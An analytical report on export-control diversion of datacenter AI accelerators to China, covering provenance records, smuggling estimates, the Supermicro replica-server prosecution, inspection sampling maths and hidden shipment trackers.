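# Physical tamper evidence and provenance tracking for datacenter accelerators

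## What is being tracked, and what counts as evidence of where it is

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as one of Nvidia's datacenter graphics processing units (GPUs). Accelerators usually reach users mounted in servers that hold eight each. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the fastest accelerators to China and several other countries, but smugglers have still moved large numbers of them into China. This is a form of diversion, the movement of controlled goods to a place or user that the export rules or the licence do not allow. In response, governments, chip companies and researchers have turned to supply-chain security methods to establish where the chips are and who uses them: inspections, trackers hidden in shipments, seals, sealed enclosures, hardware fingerprints, signed location checks and audits of cloud companies. Most of these methods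 are meant to protect or rebuild a chip's provenance, the record of its origin and of everyone who has held it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces those rules. The chips fall under classification numbers 3A090 and 4A090, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The United States has required a licence for the highest-performance chips since 2022 and has refused it by default for China, as the investigative non-profit C4ADS explains in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). BIS widened the controls in October 2023. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip it had cleared so far. McGuire criticises this decision in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Another rule took effect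 on 19 November 2026. Its main changes include licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and for datacenters that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Chinese buyers have good reasons to evade the export controls. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimated that in mid-2025 the best banned chip had about seven times the training performance of the best chip then legal to sell to China, and two to three times that of the best Chinese chip. Smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones did in the United States, and they arrived within weeks. Selling them inside China breaks no Chinese law (Epoch AI, *Diversion and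 resale*, 2026). The H200 decision has eased the shortage only a little so far. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under it.

### From design file to datacenter

An Nvidia H100 starts as a design file. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends the file to a foundry, a manufacturer that makes chips to other companies' designs; for Nvidia that is mainly TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry prints many copies of the chip on a silicon wafer and keeps records by production lot. A packaging plant cuts up the wafer, joins each processor to its memory and tests the result. Only then is the accelerator a separate object that can carry its own number. BIS already presumes that advanced chips in foundries and packaging plants fall under export controls, and the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways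 a plant can rebut that presumption when BIS has not approved or authorised the designer.

Nvidia typically sells its accelerators to partners, Supermicro and Dell among them, that build them into servers. The server maker gives the finished machine a serial number, and its production records link that number to the chips inside. From there the server goes to a cloud company or an AI developer, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers. Each of them keeps purchase orders and invoices, and whoever takes the goods across a border files a customs declaration. The datacenter at the end has installation records, a power bill and network traffic. Every sale along the way is an opening for diversion, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

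These records can be false because interested parties write most of them. Malaysia has required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025, and in October 2026 it intercepted servers worth $12.2 million on suspicion of export-control violations. The servers had been declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). An accurate record can also go out of date. Grunewald and Fist retell a case from the news site The Information in which a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a Malaysian shell company. The chips did go to a Malaysian datacenter, but some weeks later they went on to China.

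No one is responsible for combining the records. American exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and Grunewald and Fist argue that this rewards companies for knowing as little as possible about who ends up owning their chips. They propose that the owner report to BIS whenever more than 100 controlled items change owner or location abroad within three months, giving each item's serial number, new owner and new location. This would create a full provenance record, though it would still rely on the seller's own reporting.

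Chinese records sometimes show where chips ended up. *Covert Compute*, a C4ADS report (Kondi, 2026), combines Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to map three likely routes, one of which runs through universities. C4ADS read Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, often within large orders for many other products. Public contracts are good evidence that a particular institution acquired a particular chip, but poor evidence of volume, and 56 is far below the estimates given later.

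### Identity, location, integrity, use

Anyone who tracks an accelerator may want to know which unit it is, where it is, whether anyone has altered it, and who is using it for what. Evidence that answers one of these questions often doesn't help answer the others.

A serial number on a label identifies a server only while the label stays on that server. Allen, in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, cites a report that smugglers had copied serial numbers ahead of inspections. A secret number inside the chip is harder to move. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how the chipmaker Infineon considered doing final programming and testing in secure rooms, but calculated that this would turn a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. It chose instead to install a cryptographic key at the factory, which lets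 a customer confirm the chip's origin without seeing the paper trail.

Proof of origin does little against diversion, however, because a smuggled H100 is still a genuine chip. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus explains in the same article that the electronics industry has long worried about whether chips are authentic, but someone who flies a system to a forbidden country is content to run it in a private datacenter and doesn't care about its history.

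Each piece of location evidence applies to a particular time. An invoice shows where the seller expected the goods to go, and an inspector's visit establishes where they were at the time of the visit. Timed replies from the chip can come close to continuous monitoring, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) notes that they offer limited visibility during shipping and warehousing, before the chip is in use.

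Integrity matters mostly because the other answers depend on it. If somebody has replaced a chip's firmware (the low-level software that runs it) or opened its enclosure, the chip's own messages about its identity and location are much weaker evidence.

Use is the hardest to observe from outside. Avellar separates who the user is from what the user does, and recommends know-your-customer checks for the first, in which the seller examines who a buyer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. These checks screen buyers before the sale but cannot monitor anything afterwards.

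### Boxes, servers, chips and rented time

News reports use the word "chip" for several different things. US authorities have hidden location trackers in some shipments, according to a Reuters story cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), but these trackers follow the packaging or a server. Serial numbers on the outside also identify the server, and the accelerators inside can be removed with a screwdriver. Chinese retailers have advertised servers from Chinese manufacturers with banned Nvidia chips inside. Grunewald and Fist infer from this that smugglers also bring in loose modules and cards for assembly in China.

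Rented computing time has no location in the customs sense. A tenant (a customer who rents capacity on someone else's accelerators) can be in Hangzhou while the machine stays in Malaysia, as its paperwork records. A Chinese company could therefore train a model on a machine whose seals are all intact and whose location checks are all correct. Such remote use was generally legal before November 2026.

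### Terms for the evidence

*Tamper-evident* equipment is built so that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find later. It is useful only if someone inspects it, and the trace seldom narrows the time of the interference to less than the interval between two inspections.

*Tamper-responsive* equipment detects interference as it happens and reacts, for example by erasing its secret keys. It generally needs power for as long as the protection must last, including in transit and storage.

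A *seal* is a device that shows whether someone has opened a container or enclosure. Unlike a lock, it need not prevent opening. Seals are the most common form of tamper evidence, but a seal alone does not show what was in the container when someone closed it.

A *physically unclonable function* (PUF) is a circuit or material whose random manufacturing variation gives each copy its own measurable response. An inspector compares the response in the field with one recorded earlier. The variation is hard to reproduce deliberately because it is random.

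A *device key* is a secret number inside one chip that the chip uses to sign messages as itself. Anyone with the matching public number can check the signature. If the secret leaks, whoever has it can sign messages as that chip from anywhere.

*Attestation* is a signed report from a device that gives its identity and firmware state. A remote party can check the report over a network instead of visiting the device, but it is only as trustworthy as the device key and the hardware around that key.

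### Smugglers, insiders and states

How much this evidence proves depends on who is trying to defeat it. For a smuggler, Grunewald and Fist report, a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while investigators can take years to uncover what it does. They estimate that profits from three reported cases in 2024 exceeded BIS's enforcement budget for the year, about $55 million. Still, because smugglers are motivated by profit, measures that make the trade slow or expensive will deter some of them.

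A corrupt insider works for a firm that the system relies on, such as a server maker, distributor, datacenter or auditor, and can issue real documents with false contents. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, alleging that company employees diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a pass-through firm that was redirecting it to China. If prosecutors are right, the people who created the first records in the chain also falsified the hardware's destination.

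The last opponent is a state, which has money, laboratories, legal powers over local firms and access to supply chains. A state can keep inspectors out. For example, Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China. A state can also take a chip apart in a laboratory with no customer waiting for delivery, which few smugglers would pay for. The published diversion cases mostly concern brokers and company staff, so they provide much more evidence about how the methods work against smugglers and insiders than against a government.

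### How many chips

Most of the figures in public debate come from two statistical models. Grunewald and Fist's model for 2024 gives a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random from a stated range, repeats the draw many times and collects the results.

The estimate gives most weight to a route in which many small vendors bring in chips through shell companies. The number of vendors ranges from 38 to 150, because the Wall Street Journal had counted about 70 sellers and verified 25 of them. Each vendor sells between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month each, or a little under 120,000 chips a year, already close to the published median. The estimate includes a 20 percent chance that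 a further route operated alongside this one, in which up to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips and pass on 40 to 99 percent of them. Another 5 percent goes to random noise, in case the whole framework is wrong. The paper acknowledges that it looked for ways smuggling could succeed and so probably understated the difficulty.

Epoch AI estimated the smuggled total in two ways. On the export side, it listed alleged cases from indictments and investigative journalism, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled the result up for undetected cases. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of vendors by the volume per vendor, as Grunewald and Fist had done, and scaled the result up for chips that bypass the open grey market. Both estimates are in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as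 a chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100. The export side gave a median of about 530,000 and the Chinese side about 700,000. A weighted combination of the two gave roughly 660,000.

| Source | Period | Unit | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | chips | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | chips | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
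| Epoch AI | 2025 | chips | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | chips | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | H100-equivalents | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1,593,000 |

Chip counts are easy to confuse with counts of H100-equivalents. Tavenner cites an estimate from an unnamed source of "over 450,000" chips for 2024 and 2025, which fits Epoch AI's 466,000. A ChinaTalk analyst's similar figure of 452,000 counts H100-equivalents.

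The most uncertain input in Epoch AI's model is the detection rate. Epoch AI sets the median at 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gives a range of 10 to 80 percent in the main text (10 to 60 in a footnote). The true total would be 10 times the detected total if the rate is 10 percent, and 1.25 times if it is 80 percent. Epoch AI says the evidence is insufficient to choose between these rates.

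This is why known cases can give only a floor, and perhaps not even that. Feldgoise describes the ten or more schemes on public record as setting a minimum. Epoch AI, whose case list adds up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, calls that sum "neither a ceiling nor a floor", because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It still thinks the real total is almost certainly higher. About 111,000 of those H100-equivalents are chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies smuggling. Grunewald reports that Nvidia has since said it located "substantially" all of them at other warehouses. But The Information has since published an allegation, from two people who know a Megaspeed executive, that she helped arrange the movement of about 240,000 banned chips into China.

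The agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor counts and volumes from Grunewald and Fist. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's Epoch AI analysis, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Several entries in Epoch AI's case list imply a price of $25,000 to $50,000 per chip, at which the gap would cover very roughly 60,000 to 130,000 accelerators. Customs services classify goods differently, and some of the servers may have held no controlled chips, so the figure only roughly indicates what a single route could have carried.

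## Dummy servers and the inspections they were meant to pass

A seller or a government can send someone to check whether a particular buyer still has its chips, which national estimates of smuggling cannot show. *United States v. Liaw*, a criminal case in the federal court in Manhattan, concerns such inspections by the server maker Supermicro and the US Commerce Department. Prosecutors allege that the real servers were already in China by the time of the inspections, and that the defendants had filled warehouses with replicas.

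### The alleged route

Prosecutors filed the indictment under seal on 17 March 2026, and the court unsealed it two days later. It charged three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer".

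In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors describe how they think the servers reached China. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers there, and directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, identified only as "Company-1", to order servers from Supermicro as if for the firm's own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. No one involved had a licence to do this.

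Most of the records along this route would have been accurate, because Company-1 did place the orders and Supermicro did deliver them. The alleged falsehood was that Company-1 was the end user, a claim the defendants and the firm's executives allegedly supported with false documents so that Supermicro would approve the allocations. An accurate provenance record that ended with delivery to Company-1 would have looked the same as one for a legitimate customer.

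Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that billions of dollars' worth were diverted, but in March they gave both a date and a figure only for diverted shipments of at least $510 million of servers, sent between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as hardware that reached China. A letter to the Commerce Department published by the Senate Banking Committee used the $510 million figure and argued that the case showed deliberate evasion, not a gap in the rules.

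Other reported cases imply a price of $25,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that price, the $2.5 billion in purchases would buy very roughly 50,000 to 100,000 accelerators, or 6,000 to 12,000 servers with eight chips each. Purchases during the three weeks in spring 2025 would account for 1,300 to 2,500 of those servers.

### The company's audit

Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious as Company-1's purchases grew, and it put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang and Company-1's executives managed the auditors' access. They also allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it appear that Company-1 had enough datacenter space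 for its purchases.

The leases mattered because servers like these are hard to use discreetly. Each one draws roughly 10 to 14 kilowatts at full load, so the whole $2.5 billion purchase would have needed somewhere between 60 and 175 megawatts before cooling, as much as a very large datacenter. A company that kept so many machines in boxes would lose money every month as the chips aged. Even without opening a box, an auditor would have had good reason to ask where the electricity came from.

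Prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas of Supermicro's servers where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones, to make it appear that the servers were there. The Justice Department released photographs of some of the replicas in a rented warehouse, set up for an audit that Supermicro carried out in August 2025. According to Fortune, the group allegedly organised an on-site team to put the replicas in place and arranged the team's meals.

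Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* reports the allegation that Sun sent photographs and videos of the staged servers to a compliance auditor who was away from the site, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. If this is true, nobody from the seller inspected anything in that audit, and the dummy servers may hardly have been necessary. The audit file would have contained pictures of labelled boxes, chosen and taken by someone with an interest in the result.

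The compliance team was also questioning orders that Liaw, a founder and director of the company, wanted to fill. *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) recounts earlier trouble with the company's controls. Liaw resigned all his positions in 2018 after an internal investigation connected with the company's accounting, returned as an adviser in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023. In October 2024 Supermicro's auditor, EY, resigned during an audit because it could "no longer rely on management's and the Audit Committee's representations". A special committee of one board member later found no evidence of fraud. This history doesn't prove the export charges, but it is relevant to how much an outsider should trust a seller's own audit.

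### The Commerce Department's check

Prosecutors allege that the defendants later used some of the same replicas for a government inspection, a post-shipment verification that the indictment dates to December 2025. Before the inspectors came, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked replicas in a warehouse rented by Company-1, used a household appliance to help move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes, and repacked them in Supermicro's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded the work, and the Justice Department published stills.

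Asia Times (2026) places the warehouse in Thailand and dates the relabelling to August 2025. Prosecutors link the footage to the later Commerce inspection, so the August date probably comes from confusing that inspection with the company's audit.

It is not certain that the trick fooled the government. Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote in a published letter (Supermicro, 2026) that the schemes had deceived both federal authorities and the company's compliance team. Prosecutors described the staging only as an attempt to pass the inspection. In December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche said that his department had been investigating the alleged violations for over a year, so the investigation had begun by the time of the check. The officials who arranged the visit may therefore already have had reason to doubt Company-1.

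### How the scheme came to light

In March prosecutors credited an investigation by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), with the involvement of BIS, but did not explain what had started it. Their evidence includes the warehouse footage. They also describe encrypted messages about order quantities, delivery addresses in China and ways to keep the compliance team from finding out, so investigators evidently obtained some of those messages. No official account credits either inspection with finding the fraud. A lawyer named Rybicki, whom Fortune quoted in May 2026, concluded that Supermicro's compliance function had apparently not detected it.

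Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro. In August 2026 Supermicro (2026) announced the results of an internal investigation by its independent directors, carried out by the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson with forensic accountants. The investigation found that compliance staff had acted in good faith, and it found no evidence that any current member of senior management had known of the alleged scheme. The finding about management does not cover Liaw, who had left by then. The company dismissed or disciplined several employees in sales, technical support and business development. Supermicro paid for the investigation, and its announcement gives no details of how the holds on the shipments were lifted.

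Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan in October as part of a deal with prosecutors, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). He admitted four counts, including conspiracy to break the export controls. His plea establishes that he helped to divert servers to China, but prosecutors would still have to prove at trial what Liaw or Chang knew or did.

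On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaced the earlier version and added a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. It accuses him of conspiring with Liaw, Chang and others, partly on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that Nvidia had audited (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that Shao financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed, helped coordinate their shipment to China and used companies he controls to hide whom the orders were for (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (Faisal, 2026) gives further details.

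| Defendant | Position | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, 71, US citizen | Supermicro co-founder, former director and senior vice president | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, citizen of Taiwan | Former general manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office | Fugitive |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44, citizen of Taiwan | Contractor and broker | Pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026; sentencing in September 2027 |
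| Shuwei "Sam" Shao, 52, citizen of China | Accused of buying and shipping for Megaspeed | Charged in December 2026; fugitive |

Liaw, Chang and Shao each face charges of conspiring to violate the Export Controls Reform Act, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the government. The three counts carry a combined maximum of 30 years in prison.

### What a post-shipment verification involves

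BIS calls its visits to foreign buyers end-use checks. A pre-licence check, done while BIS is deciding on an export application, covers whether the buyer exists, what it does and whether the order makes sense for it. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits after delivery to see whether the goods are in the place, and with the party, named in the paperwork.

The December 2025 check came late, about seven months after shipments worth $510 million had allegedly gone to China. If Asia Times is right that Company-1 is in Thailand, BIS probably had no licence application from it to examine, because sales to companies there did not generally need a licence before November 2026. The new licence requirement lets BIS ask its questions before the goods leave.

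BIS staff use export filings and licence records to choose which shipments to verify. An export control officer, a BIS official posted to a US embassy or consulate, usually makes the visit. Sometimes BIS sends a team of agents from the United States, or commercial staff from the local embassy go instead. The visitor contacts the buyer and often the host government, visits the site, talks to the staff, asks for purchase and delivery records and checks the goods against them. If BIS cannot establish that a buyer is genuine, it can put the firm on its Unverified List. Exporters then cannot use licence exceptions for that firm and must get a signed statement from it before shipping goods that need no licence. In serious cases, the firm can go on the Entity List, which requires a licence for a much wider range of goods.

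BIS made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year in the early 2020s, including pre-licence checks, for all controlled products worldwide. About a dozen export control officers worked abroad, and one was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australasia. If the officers had done all the checks themselves, each would have made about two a week. That pace leaves time to visit a site, look at paperwork and read some labels, but very little to unpack and run servers.

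Sellers have many more staff near the goods than BIS does, and they hold the production records, but they also profit from the sale. The allegations against Liaw and Chang illustrate this conflict of interest, as does a case brought by Taiwanese prosecutors.

### An inspection that found the problem

In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people over the export to China of 74 servers with Nvidia's B300 accelerators. Tom's Hardware reported the charges in *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. The nine reportedly include a senior Nvidia manager and two Taiwan-based Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which relays an Ars Technica report. Prosecutors allege that they helped to forge documents that concealed the exports. This prosecution is separate from the American case,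 and the Supermicro employees' alleged role in it does not show that the two cases belong to one scheme.

The order was small compared with Company-1's, at 74 servers with eight chips each, or 592 accelerators. But together these servers draw about a megawatt, more than an ordinary office or small server room can supply. A site inspection reportedly found that the facility named in the paperwork could not run them, and the sale got clearance anyway.

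By that account, the inspection worked, and the failure came afterwards, when someone with authority over the sale let it go ahead. The inspector did not have to identify any chips, because a building's power supply and cooling are harder to fake than a sticker. Prosecutors allege something similar about the holds that Supermicro's compliance team placed on Company-1's shipments. In both cases, people who wanted the sale could overrule a correct warning from an inspection or audit.

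A report that is ignored can still be useful later, because US prosecutors have to show that an exporter broke the rules wilfully. If the report includes a finding that the customer cannot switch on the equipment it has ordered, the exporter will find it much harder to claim ignorance.

### How many machines to test

An inspector who does reach a warehouse with 2,000 servers cannot test them all. Sampling theory gives the number that is enough. Suppose a share *p* of the servers is missing or fake, and the inspector picks *n* of them at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − *p* of landing on a real server, so the probability that all the picks do is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The inspector finds at least one problem with probability

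P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 10 percent of the 2,000 servers are missing or fake, the chance that 30 random picks are all real machines is 0.9^30, or about 4 percent, so the inspector finds at least one problem about 96 percent of the time. This formula allows the same server to be picked twice, but excluding repeats only raises the result from 95.8 to 95.9 percent. The size of the stock also makes little difference, so 30 tests would do about as well in a warehouse of 20,000 servers with a tenth of them missing.

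The share that is missing makes a great deal of difference:

| Share missing or fake | Servers out of 2,000 | Chance that 30 tests find one | Tests for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1,000 | almost 100 percent | 5 |
| 10 percent | 200 | 96 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 100 | 79 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 20 | 26 percent | 299 |

The last column slightly overstates the number of tests needed for a stock of only 2,000, where about 280 would be enough in the bottom row. Sampling is therefore very good at catching wholesale diversion but poor at catching the gradual diversion of a few servers. Twenty missing servers hold 160 accelerators, worth perhaps $4 million to $8 million, and an inspector who tests 30 machines will miss them about three times out of four.

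The scheme alleged in *Liaw* would have been among the easiest in this table to detect. If thousands of replicas had replaced the real servers, and none of the real ones remained, a genuine test of any one machine would have exposed it. The alleged deception depended on the auditors and inspectors lacking a random choice of machines, a genuine test, or both, rather than on the size of their sample.

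To choose servers at random, the inspector draws serial numbers from the seller's delivery records and asks to see those machines. If the host decides which 30 to present, all 30 can be real whatever has happened to the others. Picking from the servers on the floor is also weak, because it can't select a server that has already left the country. An inspector who did this would at least have to count the machines against the list too.

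An inspection is a real test if a fake server would fail it. If 10 percent of the stock is fake, checking 30 servers at random finds at least one fake 96 percent of the time, provided the inspection recognises every fake. If a quick inspection recognises only half of them, each random pick has a 5 percent chance of exposing a fake, and 30 picks find one 79 percent of the time. If the inspection recognises none, no sample size helps. For example, reading all 2,000 labels in a warehouse of correctly labelled replicas would reveal nothing.

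### Reading a label and testing a machine

In the relabelling that prosecutors describe, moving the serial-number stickers required no skill or special equipment. Reading the number from the running machine is a stronger check, because a hollow replica cannot start up, but software can change the number it displays. A late-2024 Reuters report, carried by Business Standard, described smugglers who had in some cases altered the serial numbers in servers' operating systems. Those servers were real and working, so an inspector who checked only whether they were switched on would have found nothing wrong.

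More convincing tests make the hardware do something that a replica or a less powerful chip cannot. Timing a demanding computation against the speed expected of an H100 or a B200 can show that the server contains accelerators of about that power, but not which ones. To identify an individual chip, the inspector needs something unique to it, such as a signature made with its device key, which can be checked against the manufacturer's record for the serial number on the invoice.

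These tests require the server to be unpacked, powered and cooled, and a warehouse generally can't run even a few servers at 10 kilowatts or more. Boxed servers are therefore the hardest to verify properly. Servers may reasonably still be in their boxes shortly after delivery, so an inspector has no immediate grounds for complaint, but this explanation becomes less plausible as the months pass. By August 2025, the servers that Company-1 had bought in the spring had supposedly been waiting for at least three months, even though they were expensive and in short supply.

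### Notice, consent and the time between visits

The alleged staging took place before the Commerce inspection, in anticipation of it. Advance notice gives the host time to prepare. Getting thousands of replicas and a team to install them takes weeks, so a visit at a day's notice would have made the alleged deception harder. It would still have been possible if the replicas had been in place since the company's own audit in August.

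BIS can shorten the notice it gives before an inspection but usually cannot eliminate it, because its officers have no police powers abroad. They need the owner's permission to enter a warehouse and, in many countries, the government's agreement to the visit. In China, the Commerce Ministry arranges the checks and its officials accompany the inspectors. A smuggler can only delay inspectors or deceive them, but a government can refuse a visa, postpone the visit, limit which rooms the inspectors see or forbid local companies to answer their questions, all without fraud.

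BIS responded to such delays in October 2022 by setting two deadlines. If a host government has prevented a check for 60 days, BIS can begin to place the company on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it can begin the process for the Entity List. This penalizes the buyer for a refusal but doesn't locate the chips, and a state that already has the hardware it wanted may be willing to lose one trading company.

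Grunewald and Fist describe about 2,400 H100s that spent weeks in Malaysia. An unannounced inspection during those weeks would have found nothing missing, even with random selection and proper tests. BIS has about a dozen officers abroad, so it cannot return to each site often, and visits cost far more than a remote check that a server can complete automatically. A buyer who has just passed an inspection can reasonably expect not to see another inspector for months.

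## Hidden trackers in shipments, and tracing a chip back to its seller

A location tracker hidden in a shipment can report where the goods go between inspections. On 13 August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI chips. The story, which Maritime Professional reprinted as *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025), relied on unnamed sources, two with direct knowledge of the practice and five others in the server trade.

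The authorities used trackers only in shipments they were investigating and considered likely to end up in China. BIS typically takes part, sometimes with the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. Reuters could not establish how often they had done this with chips, or since when. The technique is old. In 1985, customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a Hughes Aircraft crate at a Houston airport and installed a tracking device in it. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) describes its use on chip shipments as fairly new.

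The trade sources described trackers, usually hidden in the packaging, in shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers that contained Nvidia and AMD chips. A 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. The sources did not know who had installed the trackers or where along the route.

Export enforcement agents sometimes install a tracker with only administrative approval. At other times they get a warrant from a judge, which makes it easier to use the location data in a criminal trial. If the company shipping the goods is not a suspect, agents may tell it about the tracker and ask for its consent, but they can also act without its knowledge.

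Dell told Reuters it was not aware of any government initiative to put trackers in its shipments. Supermicro said it does not disclose its security practices. Nvidia declined to comment at first, but a few days later I-Connect007's *U.S. Uses Secret Trackers to Trace AI Chips Diverted to China* (2025) quoted the company as saying, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products". This leaves open whether the government installs them. China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter. Two weeks earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its chips. Nvidia denies that its chips have backdoors.

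Some smugglers already knew about the trackers. Two resellers based in China told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for them, and a third person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing them. In a California case from the same month, an agent's affidavit quotes a message to one of the defendants about servers with H200 chips: "Pay attention to see if there is a tracker on it".

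### What a tracker's path proves

A tracker reports its own position, so drawing conclusions about the chips requires assuming that the tracker is still in the box and that the chips are still with it. Both assumptions are safest at the start of the journey, particularly if agents opened the box themselves and noted the serial numbers. They become weaker each time someone else handles the goods.

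A signal from Hong Kong is good evidence that a box addressed to Malaysia went to Hong Kong. It doesn't identify the accelerators inside, and it gives little evidence of where they went after unpacking, since a tracker in the packaging stays with the packaging. A tracker inside the server remains useful for longer, until someone finds it, its battery runs out or the accelerators move to another machine. A lost signal is hard to interpret, because a tracker that someone has removed looks the same from a distance as one that has failed.

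The results also cannot show how common smuggling is, because the authorities choose shipments they already suspect. Even if most of the tracked boxes reached China, that share would not apply to ordinary shipments. Published accounts of the trackers do not narrow down the detection rate in Epoch AI's model.

Trackers are useful against smugglers even when they fail, because searching every server takes time and a missed device can expose a whole route. They are less of a threat to a state, since its customs officers can search goods openly on arrival without risking arrest, and a state buyer loses little if Washington learns that one shipment got through.

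### Operation Gatekeeper

The published evidence in the US government's Operation Gatekeeper prosecution comes mostly from export filings, chat messages and people who gave information. The Justice Department announced the case in December 2025 in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. More than $50 million of the funding came from China.

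Hsu bought the chips from Lenovo, according to The Wire China, which reconstructed the purchases from court papers. He first ordered 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight accelerators, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance team that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina in November 2024, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

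The second order was worth $55.6 million and covered 300 baseboards with 2,400 chips. Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired $1.5 million to Hao Global on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the user. BIS agents stopped the first 32 boards in Atlanta in February. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that the shipping information was incorrect and misclassified the goods.

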